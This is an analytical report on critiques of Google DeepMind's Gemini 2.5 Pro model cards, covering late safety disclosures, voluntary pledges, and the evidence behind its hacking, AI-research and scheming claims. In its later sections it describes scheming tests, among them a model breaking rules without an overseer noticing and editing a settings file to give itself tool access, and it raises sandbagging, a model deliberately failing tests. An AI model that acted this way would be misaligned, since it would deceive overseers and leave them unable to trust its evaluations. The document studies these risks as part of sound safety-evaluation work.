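# AI Safety Claims' review of Google DeepMind's Gemini model cards

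## What the AI Safety Claims site is and what it checks

AI Safety Claims Analysis is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI governance, compares what AI companies say about the dangers of their models with the test results they publish. He launched it in beta in May 2025. It focuses on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models) run these tests on their most capable models. They report some of the results in a model card, which some companies call a system card, that describes a model's uses, limits and safety testing.

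The companies choose the tests, run them and decide what the scores mean. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that no mechanism holds them to account for doing this well. In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman (2025) described his site as "mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals" and, as far as he knew, the only resource devoted to these evaluations and to what companies plan to do if a model proves dangerous.

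### From AI Lab Watch to AI Safety Claims

Stein-Perlman launched an earlier, related site, AI Lab Watch, in April 2024. It was a scorecard of what the leading AI companies were doing about safety. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) describes it as an unfunded, unaffiliated project with no staff but himself. He had first meant it to attract public attention, but some weeks before the launch he concluded that it would not, and he published it largely to find out whether it was worth continuing. In May 2024 he criticized Google's safety policy in a post titled *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*.

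On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced in *AI Lab Watch*, the blog that accompanies the scorecard, that he had rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and was starting a second site, AI Safety Claims, on companies' risk assessment. In a 9 June post, he set out the site's general argument, that the companies' reports mostly fail to support their conclusions. In July he added a page on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and said he would generally write a shorter, more accessible blog post for each new page. The verdicts cited below come from his posts, which condense the site's pages.

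A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards prevent misuse of the ones it has. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, observed on 27 August that four companies, including Google DeepMind, had moved to the second argument about biological weapons risk within about three months. He expanded the scope of AI Safety Claims in response, announcing in the same post that the site had a small scorecard on safeguards. He also warned that he had not updated parts of the site for GPT-5 or for recent news about xAI.

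That scorecard is the latest known addition to the site. Stein-Perlman had meant to announce new pages on his blog, AI Lab Watch, but the blog appears to have gone quiet. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* directory page dates the most recent issue to September 2025, and the listing was compiled about nine months later. By September 2026, his forum profile described his work as research for philanthropy and listed AI Lab Watch under "Previously". The profile does not mention AI Safety Claims, so it is unclear whether he has closed that site too. AI Safety Claims has probably not been updated since autumn 2025, so it is safest to read it as a review of that year's models.

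### The July 2025 scores

In the version of AI Lab Watch current to 13 July 2025, Stein-Perlman graded seven companies in seven categories and combined the grades into a weighted total. Google DeepMind came second with 21%, behind Anthropic with 27% and ahead of OpenAI with 17%. No other company got more than 5%.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 44% |
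| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 8% | 3% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 68% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 35% |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 14% |
| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **21%** | **27%** |

Most of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind on this scorecard comes from risk assessment, which covers the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the sharing of risk information. These two categories add about 14.7 points to Anthropic's total and 8.9 to Google DeepMind's. The companies are nearly level on the other five categories combined, with 12.8 points for Anthropic and 12.2 for Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind has the higher grade in three of them.

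Stein-Perlman wrote on the scorecard that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and that the weights and many individual scores were judgment calls. When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), one reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he was uneasy about them. He answered that they conveyed real information and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. That is a fair complaint about the absolute values. It is a weaker objection to comparing two companies, because the same person graded both against the same criteria, though every score still depends on his judgment.

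Such a scorecard also depends on public evidence, so a company that does good work without disclosing it will score badly. When the first version appeared in 2024, a commenter said Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but said he had found it hard to measure the quality of a company's security using objective criteria and public information.

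### How he reads a model card

AI Safety Claims relies on the same kind of evidence. Stein-Perlman reviewed the companies' reports without access to their models or internal records. He identified what a company claimed, typically that a model lacks some dangerous capability, and looked for its explanation of how the reported results supported that claim. He asked, for example, how a score on a set of biology questions translates into help for a would-be attacker, whether the company compared the model with human experts, and what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

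These questions need no special expertise, and a company could answer them in a few paragraphs. Stein-Perlman said in June 2025 that reporting results, explaining how to interpret them and stating what would change the company's mind "should be easy". He acknowledged that his other requests, for better elicitation and real accountability, would take more effort.

Elicitation means the tools, prompts and number of attempts that testers give a model to bring out its full ability. The tests are supposed to show what a determined user could get the model to do, so if testers withhold a tool that such a user would have, or let the model stop too early, the score will understate the danger. One of Stein-Perlman's examples involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. On part of that set, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet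 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason for the gap, but he thought Anthropic should explain it to readers.

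The number of attempts can matter just as much. Under a rule called pass@k, testers count a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten scores about 10% with one try per task and about 65% with ten independent tries. Anthropic once planned to allow ten tries, reasoning that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time until it succeeds far more often. Stein-Perlman agreed and added that real users can often try several times and keep the best output.

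He acknowledged that this part of the review is patchy. He considered a systematic analysis impossible because companies disclose so little about elicitation, and he called his examples "cherry-picked". The examples show that poor elicitation happens and can badly distort a result, but readers can tell how badly it distorted any particular one of Google's tests only if Google has published enough detail.

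One reader of the June post raised a more basic objection, calling the exercise a bit circular and asking who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Much of the method avoids this problem, because anyone can read a company's report and check whether it states a threshold. The objection is stronger for elicitation, because there is no agreed standard for how much effort testers should make, and "inadequate" in the posts means inadequate in Stein-Perlman's opinion. Another commenter thought high thresholds were defensible, since current tests do not require the long-term memory or continuous learning that real work does. On that view, a high score is weak evidence of danger, and under-elicitation matters less than the posts suggest.

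In a comment headed "So what?", Stein-Perlman wrote that perhaps dangerous capability evaluations "don't really matter". He did not expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions to train and release models, although the usual argument for the evaluations is that they warn a company in time for it to respond. He also could not really see them helping governments. He built the site anyway because the evaluations are a central part of how companies say they will handle very dangerous models, and because nobody else had written up how poorly the companies were doing them. In August he gave another reason. He thought that almost all the risk comes from future models, and that current practice is worth studying as evidence of how honest, transparent and well prepared the companies are.

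### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's claims about Gemini depend on terms that it defined in its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Google adopted version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and this version was in force when Stein-Perlman reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures against it. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

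| CCL in version 2.0 | What a model at this level could do | Google's recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Give a poorly resourced actor enough scientific help to raise substantially its ability to cause mass casualties | Security level 2 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security | Security level 2 |
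| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Security level 2 |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Security level 3 |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | Security level 4 |
| Instrumental reasoning 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
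| Instrumental reasoning 2 | Do the same even while Google monitors its outputs | Still under research |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, for how well a developer protects a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) against theft. For the misuse CCLs, Google also promised safeguards against harmful use, such as filters, and a written safety case that an internal governance body must find adequate before general release.

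Google periodically runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets each evaluation's alert threshold low enough to flag a CCL the model might reach before the next round of tests. A model that crosses the threshold may not have reached the CCL, but Google must then assess how close it is, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, which can include halting deployment or further development.

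When Google writes that a model has not reached a CCL, it is reporting a judgment. To confirm it, an outsider would need to know where the alert threshold lies, how the test relates to the harm the CCL describes, and whether the elicitation was good enough for a low score to reflect a real limit of the model. Google gave no numbers for its alert thresholds in the main text of version 2.0. Under its disclosure terms, Google would "aim to share information" with government authorities, where appropriate, if a model reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Those terms did not commit Google to publishing the evidence that a model had stayed below a CCL.

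A judgment of this kind can be correct and still lack support. Meta once inferred from low scores that its models were far from dangerous at hacking. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model was not dangerous, but the tests had given Meta no grounds for saying so. He applied the same distinction to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its contemporaries from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had said that these models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but "they certainly didn't show that", he said in August. He was criticizing the published evidence, not claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a CCL.

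Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reached version 3.0 on 22 September, after both Gemini reviews. Google added harmful manipulation to the misuse risks, moved machine learning R&D into a category of its own, and labelled the CCLs for misalignment exploratory. It also specified that it will deem the severe risk acceptable for further development and deployment when an assessment finds that a model has reached no CCL. The framework requires no safety case for such a model, so the argument that the risk is acceptable depends on that finding.

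In the same version, Google conceded much of what critics say about elicitation. It wrote that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its evaluations must be conservative. It made an exception for machine learning R&D, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself. There, it may base the alert threshold on its own record of speeding up research instead of on test scores. That may well be the better measure, but a reader with only the model card would find it much harder to check.

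## The late and brief model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card 22 days later, on 16 April. That card contained no dangerous capability results. Google added them on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release.

Journalists, campaigners and British lawmakers made most of the complaints about the delay. Stein-Perlman's posts on Gemini 2.5 Pro are about a separate issue, the quality of the evidence in the card.

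### What Google published and when

| Date in 2025 | Days since public access | What Google released | What it added on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" | Nothing |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card, seven pages | A mention of framework evaluations, without results |
| 28 April | 34 | Expanded card, 17 pages | First results, and first mention of outside testers |
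| 9 May | 45 | Card updated for a new version of the model | Some repeated hacking tests, and revised results on AI research and scheming |
| Late June | About 90 | Technical report | No names for the outside testers |

The safety figures in the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) concern everyday harms. They compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on measures such as how often it broke Google's content rules and whether its refusals sounded preachy. On severe risks, Google promised regular reports on dangerous capability evaluations, "including one coming soon".

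Twelve days later, Google added those results to the card. Google marked its later changes in the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), so most of the April additions are still identifiable. In April, Google reported on all four of its risk areas and concluded that the model had reached no CCL. It also disclosed that the model had crossed the early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, more than a month after people began using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

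The May update covered a new version of the model, labelled 05-06. Google repeated some of the hacking tests and checked child safety. For the other severe risks, it relied on the March model's results, reasoning that the new version was unlikely to reach a CCL because the March model had stayed below the alert thresholds. Google also recalculated the March model's scores on AI research tasks and replaced that model's scheming results with those from newer tests.

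Some of the everyday safety figures for the March model also changed. In the first card, its rate of rule-breaking in text was 3.6% lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but by 9 May the figure was 7.0%. For images, the improvement shrank from 4.2% to 0.8%. Google said that it had improved its evaluations and that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. This is reasonable, but it means that anyone citing the card needs to give the version's date.

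Google had also promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models left preview and became generally available. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates a longer report to late June, "months after the full version was released". If "full version" means the generally available version, the gap must have been under eight weeks, because Google still described general availability as a future event on 9 May. The longer report came about three months after the public first got the model.

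### Whether the tests came before the release

Late publication is less worrying if the company finished its tests before releasing the model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote a statement that a Google DeepMind spokesperson first gave Fortune magazine on 2 April. The spokesperson said that "pre-release testing" had included development evaluations and assurance evaluations (checks by staff outside the team that builds the model), and that a report was "forthcoming". In that statement, the spokesperson did not mention the dangerous capability evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework.

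Google's model cards don't make clear whether it ran the framework evaluations before release. In the April version, Google wrote that it had conducted a range of evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework evaluations among them. By 9 May, it had removed the words "prior to release" and moved the framework evaluations to a separate section. There it said that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

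The rewording may be only an editorial change. But Google's framework allows this kind of reasoning, which is why its alert thresholds are low. Google could have followed its own policy and still released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing the dangerous capability tests. The dates of those tests would settle the matter, but the card does not give them.

The day after the first card appeared, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had called it "meager". He thought its gaps suggested that Google had still not finished its safety testing. He also considered another explanation, that Google had adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Google weakened that explanation on 28 April by publishing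 results while the model was still in preview, but it has published nothing that rules out unfinished testing.

Bankston also worried about Google's plan to issue its fuller safety report "once per model family". Developers often adapt a model for a particular use, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the adapted version can behave quite differently. He warned that Google might not publish separate results for such versions under this plan. The May update is mildly reassuring, since Google revised the card for a new version within the family, although it repeated only a small part of the testing.

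Other specialists also criticized the card. According to *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the institute's co-founder Peter Wildeford discussed the card with TechCrunch, and his comments reflected wider concern about how companies disclose risks.

### The "experimental" label

Google's main explanation for the missing card was that the model was not yet a full release. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental". According to TIME's later summary of her account, Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, when it publishes a model card. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

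This would be a good reason to delay the card for a small trial. But TIME reported that Google had rolled the model out to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi spoke. Google said at the time that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

Google applied the "experimental" and "preview" labels to the same model, which had no card in March and got one in April. In the April card, Google called the model a "preview", but it had run the benchmarks on the experimental model of 25 March. In the May card, it stated that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now appear as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google published the April card at the preview stage, without waiting for the production launch that Doshi had described.

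### What Google had promised at the White House

In July 2023 Google and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. As Nolan and Kahn quote the pledge, each report should include the company's safety evaluations, "including in areas such as dangerous capabilities", as far as it can responsibly disclose them. It should also cover the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

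The pledge applies to public releases, with no exception for experimental ones. It is harder to judge whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was powerful enough to be covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the pledge's original scope as models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Google's first card gave rivals' scores on ten benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on seven and trailed on two coding tests and one test of factual recall, counting single-attempt scores where the card also listed multiple-attempt ones. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

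When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope of the commitments to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets that condition, since Google described it as its most advanced model for complex tasks. Nolan and Kahn were probably right to treat the model as covered under either wording.

The claim that Google broke the pledge by publishing late is harder to support. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline, so the claim depends on reading a promise to report on each release as a promise to report at the time of release. That is the natural reading if the purpose is to inform people who are about to use the model, but Google never accepted it. On 17 April a spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

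The charge of missing content is stronger. The first card lacked the dangerous capability results that the pledge specifically mentions. The 9 May version includes them, but its results for everyday harms still come only from automated tests, not human red teaming, and it does not discuss bias in the model's answers.

Wang and colleagues found that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and that much of their wording is too vague for outsiders to decide whether a company has complied. Google was among the six highest-scoring companies in their assessment, all of which scored at least 60%. However, their evidence ends in December 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro was released.

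### What Google had promised in Seoul

Google made a second set of voluntary promises in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This is a lower bar than the original White House scope, and it takes no account of what a company calls its release. Three of the paragraphs bear on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

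- **Paragraph I:** companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate".
- **Paragraph VII:** they will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.
- **Paragraph VIII:** they will explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing risks.

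The "experimental" label could matter only to Paragraph I, which imposes a duty before deployment but does not define "deployment". A company might argue that a trial is not deployment, but the argument is weak for a model that anyone can use for free. Google has not needed the label for this purpose, because it says it tested the model before releasing it.

The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google broke the spirit of Paragraph I by publishing its first safety report late and without mentioning outside testers. This is not a strong argument, because Paragraph I is about assessing risks, which a company can do without publishing anything. The record better supports PauseAI's other charge, that Google explicitly broke Paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

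### Outside testing and the lawmakers' letter

Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In April 2025 Fortune asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" to the card. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google did not identify the testers in any later technical report up to June.

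On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The press reported 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed. They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timetable for future safety reports, name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

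The signatories wrote that only a "minimal" card had appeared a month after release. This was not quite fair, because they did not mention that Google had since published detailed results. But their complaint about outside evaluations was accurate, because Google had still not named any testers.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, it had given UK AISI the model only after the release on 25 March, so UK AISI's work was not pre-deployment testing, though someone who read only the spokesperson's statement might assume it was.

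Google's answers supplied much of what Paragraph VIII requires, but they came five months after release and through a journalist. Google did not say what the testers had examined or found. In the replies that TIME and Nolan reported, it also did not define deployment or commit to a timetable.

Other companies were also late. OpenAI took the same 22 days to issue a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. He wanted "real regulation" in place of company pledges. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model.

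### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

A more recent assessment ranks Google DeepMind near the top of a weak field for openness. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers gave the company a B- for information sharing and a C overall. OpenAI got the same grades, and Anthropic got a B+ and a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

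The B- is based on ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the instructions that govern its models, whether it has signed voluntary codes, how it reports serious incidents and what positions it takes on regulation. None of them measures how soon after a release the company publishes its safety results.

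## Gemini 2.5 Pro: the claims about hacking, AI research and scheming

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its CCLs for hacking, AI research or scheming. The model came closest on hacking, where it had crossed the early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Stein-Perlman also discussed the hacking claim more than the other two. In his posts of May and June 2025, he mentions the AI research tests mainly to note a change in how Google scored them, and he gives no verdict on scheming.

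### The hacking tests

Google has two hacking CCLs, autonomy (carrying out whole attacks) and uplift (cutting human attackers' costs tenfold). It tests for both with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. Google uses an older suite of these challenges only for the autonomy level. It reasons that a model that does badly on them cannot automate an attack, but might still speed up a human attacker at stages the suite does not cover. For the uplift level, it built a newer benchmark around four skills: gathering information on a target, writing hacking tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden. Google rates the easy challenges at the level of a college student, the medium ones at graduate student level, and the hard ones at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional.

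The first two columns of scores below come from the model card of 9 May 2025. The third comes from the longer technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and covers versions of the model up to early June.

| Challenges solved | March version | May version | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older suite, easy | 75 of 76 | Not repeated | 74 of 76 |
| Older suite, medium | 10 of 13 | Not repeated | 11 of 13 |
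| Older suite, hard | 1 of 13 | Not repeated | 1 of 13 |
| Newer benchmark, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Newer benchmark, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Newer benchmark, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

In the card, Google argued that the model was below the uplift CCL because it "still struggles with most of our hard challenges". Google considers these challenges representative of real attacks. By the time of the technical report, the model had solved half of the hard challenges. Google changed "most" to "many" in the report and called the performance surprisingly high, but still concluded that the model was below the CCL.

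Google took the early warning seriously in both documents. It thought a revised model in the next few months might reach the CCL, and it promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. But it did not say how many hard challenges a model would have to solve to trigger the warning, or what result would mean it had reached the CCL.

### Two verdicts on the hacking claim

When Stein-Perlman announced AI Safety Claims in May 2025, he wrote that Google had not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous hacking abilities. He thought the tests seemed good but the elicitation was probably poor. With better elicitation, he thought, the same tests might well reveal dangerous capabilities. He complained that Google had stated no threshold and made no comparison with human performance. It had also denied the model internet access and disclosed almost nothing about its other tools or the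 number of attempts. He added that he had heard Google allowed at least ten attempts, but did not say from whom.

He was milder two weeks later in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. He now considered the scores low enough to suggest that Google's models were not dangerous in this area, and objected only that Google had not disclosed its thresholds or what would change its mind. He did not explain the shift, and the technical report cannot be the reason, because Google published it later in June.

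The two verdicts are partly compatible, because low scores can suggest that a model is safe without showing that it is. They differ mainly on elicitation. In June he still accused the companies in general of underestimating their models, but he no longer made this criticism of Google's hacking tests.

### Which objections hold up

In the technical report, Google answered the complaint about attempts, and the rumour was roughly right. Google allowed between 10 and 50 attempts per challenge, and between 30 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the newer benchmark. A chart for the older suite gives 5 to 30. Google scored the results using pass@k.

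Under this rule, a model can get credit for challenges it rarely solves. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 10% chance per attempt, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, for ten attempts and over 99% for 50. A challenge that the model solves only 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of counting as solved after 50 attempts.

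A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would fail 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate with the tools it had was therefore probably well below 10% on the six hard challenges it never solved.

But more attempts cannot make up for a missing tool. According to the technical report, the model could run commands and Python scripts on a computer, and a simple program prompted it to plan and to revise its plans. Stein-Perlman's evidence that it had no internet access was a footnote saying that Google had removed five easy challenges because they needed it. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) supports his broader reading, because it lists web search among the tools that the company gave to Gemini 3 Pro and to none of the earlier models.

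This objection is valid because a real attacker can search the web, but nobody has published a measurement of how much difference it made. One reader of the June post claimed to have found previously unknown software vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and blamed low official scores on testers' lack of skill. The reader gave no details, and the claim is about another company's model.

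The complaint that there is no human comparison is only partly fair. Google relates each difficulty level to a type of person, but it gives no scores for people on the same challenges, so a reader cannot tell whether an experienced professional would solve all twelve hard challenges in a day or only half of them in a week.

Outside testers tried the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on simulated corporate networks. Google reported that they found it capable and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google published none of their scores, and they did not test the final version.

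The remaining objection is the missing threshold, the only one Stein-Perlman made in both posts, and the technical report does not answer it. The published scores make it plausible that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the uplift CCL, but nobody outside Google can check that judgment, because Google has not stated how solving six of twelve hard challenges relates to a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack.

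### The AI research score

To test the model's AI research ability, Google used RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks. Google ran five of them, leaving out the two that require internet access. In one task, the model has to make a training script run faster without changing the result. Each score is the model's improvement on a poor starting solution, divided by the improvement a good human-written solution makes. A model that matches the human solution scores 1.

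Stein-Perlman wrote in June that Google had first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt, and had later changed it to about 0.72 by counting several. In the card of 9 May, Google gives 0.73 and notes that it recalculated the result using METR's methodology. That version does not include the 0.15, so his post is the source for that figure. But Google still wrote in the card that the model achieved "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average, which fits the lower score. This is hard to reconcile with 0.73 unless the sentence describes typical attempts and the score describes the best ones.

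METR's method gives the model a total of 32 hours per task, divided into many short runs or fewer long ones. In the technical report, Google describes using either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google did more runs than this, repeatedly drew random samples of the permitted size, and took the best score in each sample. For one task it averaged the scores instead, because the model could not see its score and so could not have picked its best attempt.

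This is a reasonable way to measure usefulness in research. Two summaries of the same model's work differ fivefold, which supports Stein-Perlman's point that the reporting method matters a great deal.

Neither score is close to the autonomy CCL for AI research, which requires full automation. RE-Bench covers a small part of the research process, with tasks on which human experts can make good progress in eight hours. But the higher score weakens the reason Google gave in the May card, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "still far from matching human performance" on the benchmark, which fits a score of 0.15 much better than 0.73.

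Google gave a different reason in the technical report. The model's best runs now scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, beating those solutions on two tasks. Google explained that its alert threshold was a particular average score, which it had set above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge. A high threshold makes sense for such tasks, but Google did not publish the number and had not mentioned in the May card that the threshold was above human performance.

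Google had no dedicated test for the other AI research CCL, a substantial speed-up of AI progress, and answered "Likely no" on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached it. It argued that a model below the alert threshold for automating research was unlikely to speed up much of that research. But in its discussion of hacking, Google recognized that a model can speed up people's work on a task it cannot automate. Google was probably right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because doubling the pace of AI progress is a demanding standard. Still, RE-Bench does not measure how much faster researchers work with a model's help.

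### The scheming tests

Scheming means pursuing hidden goals without being caught. Google tests for stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that a model would need to scheme. In one of the five stealth challenges, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, provided an overseer does not notice. Situational awareness means that the model understands its own setup and can act on it. In one of the eleven situational awareness challenges, the model has to edit a settings file to give itself access to a tool.

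Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven on situational awareness. Google says in the technical report that the model attempted each challenge 50 times, in a setup that prompted it to reason and reflect. The model never succeeded at eight of the situational awareness challenges. It did better at stealth, with success rates of about 44% and 35% on two challenges, which Google described as similar to human performance.

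Google concluded that the model was not competent enough at both abilities to reach the first scheming CCL or the stricter second one. It again gave no numerical threshold. An outside group that tested the May version found its scheming ability similar to other models' and judged it incapable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming.

### An external review of the scheming argument

Google published a separate paper in 2025 with a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The first premise is that a model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to Google's tests.

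*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) assessed this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method for reviewing safety cases in industries where failures can be lethal. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They listed possible flaws in each step of the argument, worked out for themselves ways a model inside Google might cause severe harm, and wrote three counterarguments to the safety case.

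The reviewers found the first premise poorly supported. Google had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody needed to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

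CrowdStrike is a good example because it shows how much damage a single approved change can do. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses were below the $1 billion at which the reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts. Both cases were accidents, and a model that meant to do harm would still have to get its change past the people checking it. But the examples suggest that this might take much less stealth than a highly skilled human has.

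On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities on Google's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in actual use. They considered the situational awareness tests too narrow and pointed out that Google had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

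The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google had used it to make one or meant it as exploratory research. That standard may be too harsh for a research paper. They praised Google for publishing the argument and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the immaturity of the whole field.

Their method goes further than Stein-Perlman's. He accepted Google's definition of a dangerous capability and asked whether the published scores showed that the model lacked it. They also asked whether the definition was right, and whether a model could cause severe harm without the abilities that Google tests for. They had some contact with Google. One of the safety case's authors clarified its main claim before they began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. Still, both reviews relied almost entirely on public documents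 and found that Google had left important terms or thresholds undefined.

### What Google disclosed about later models

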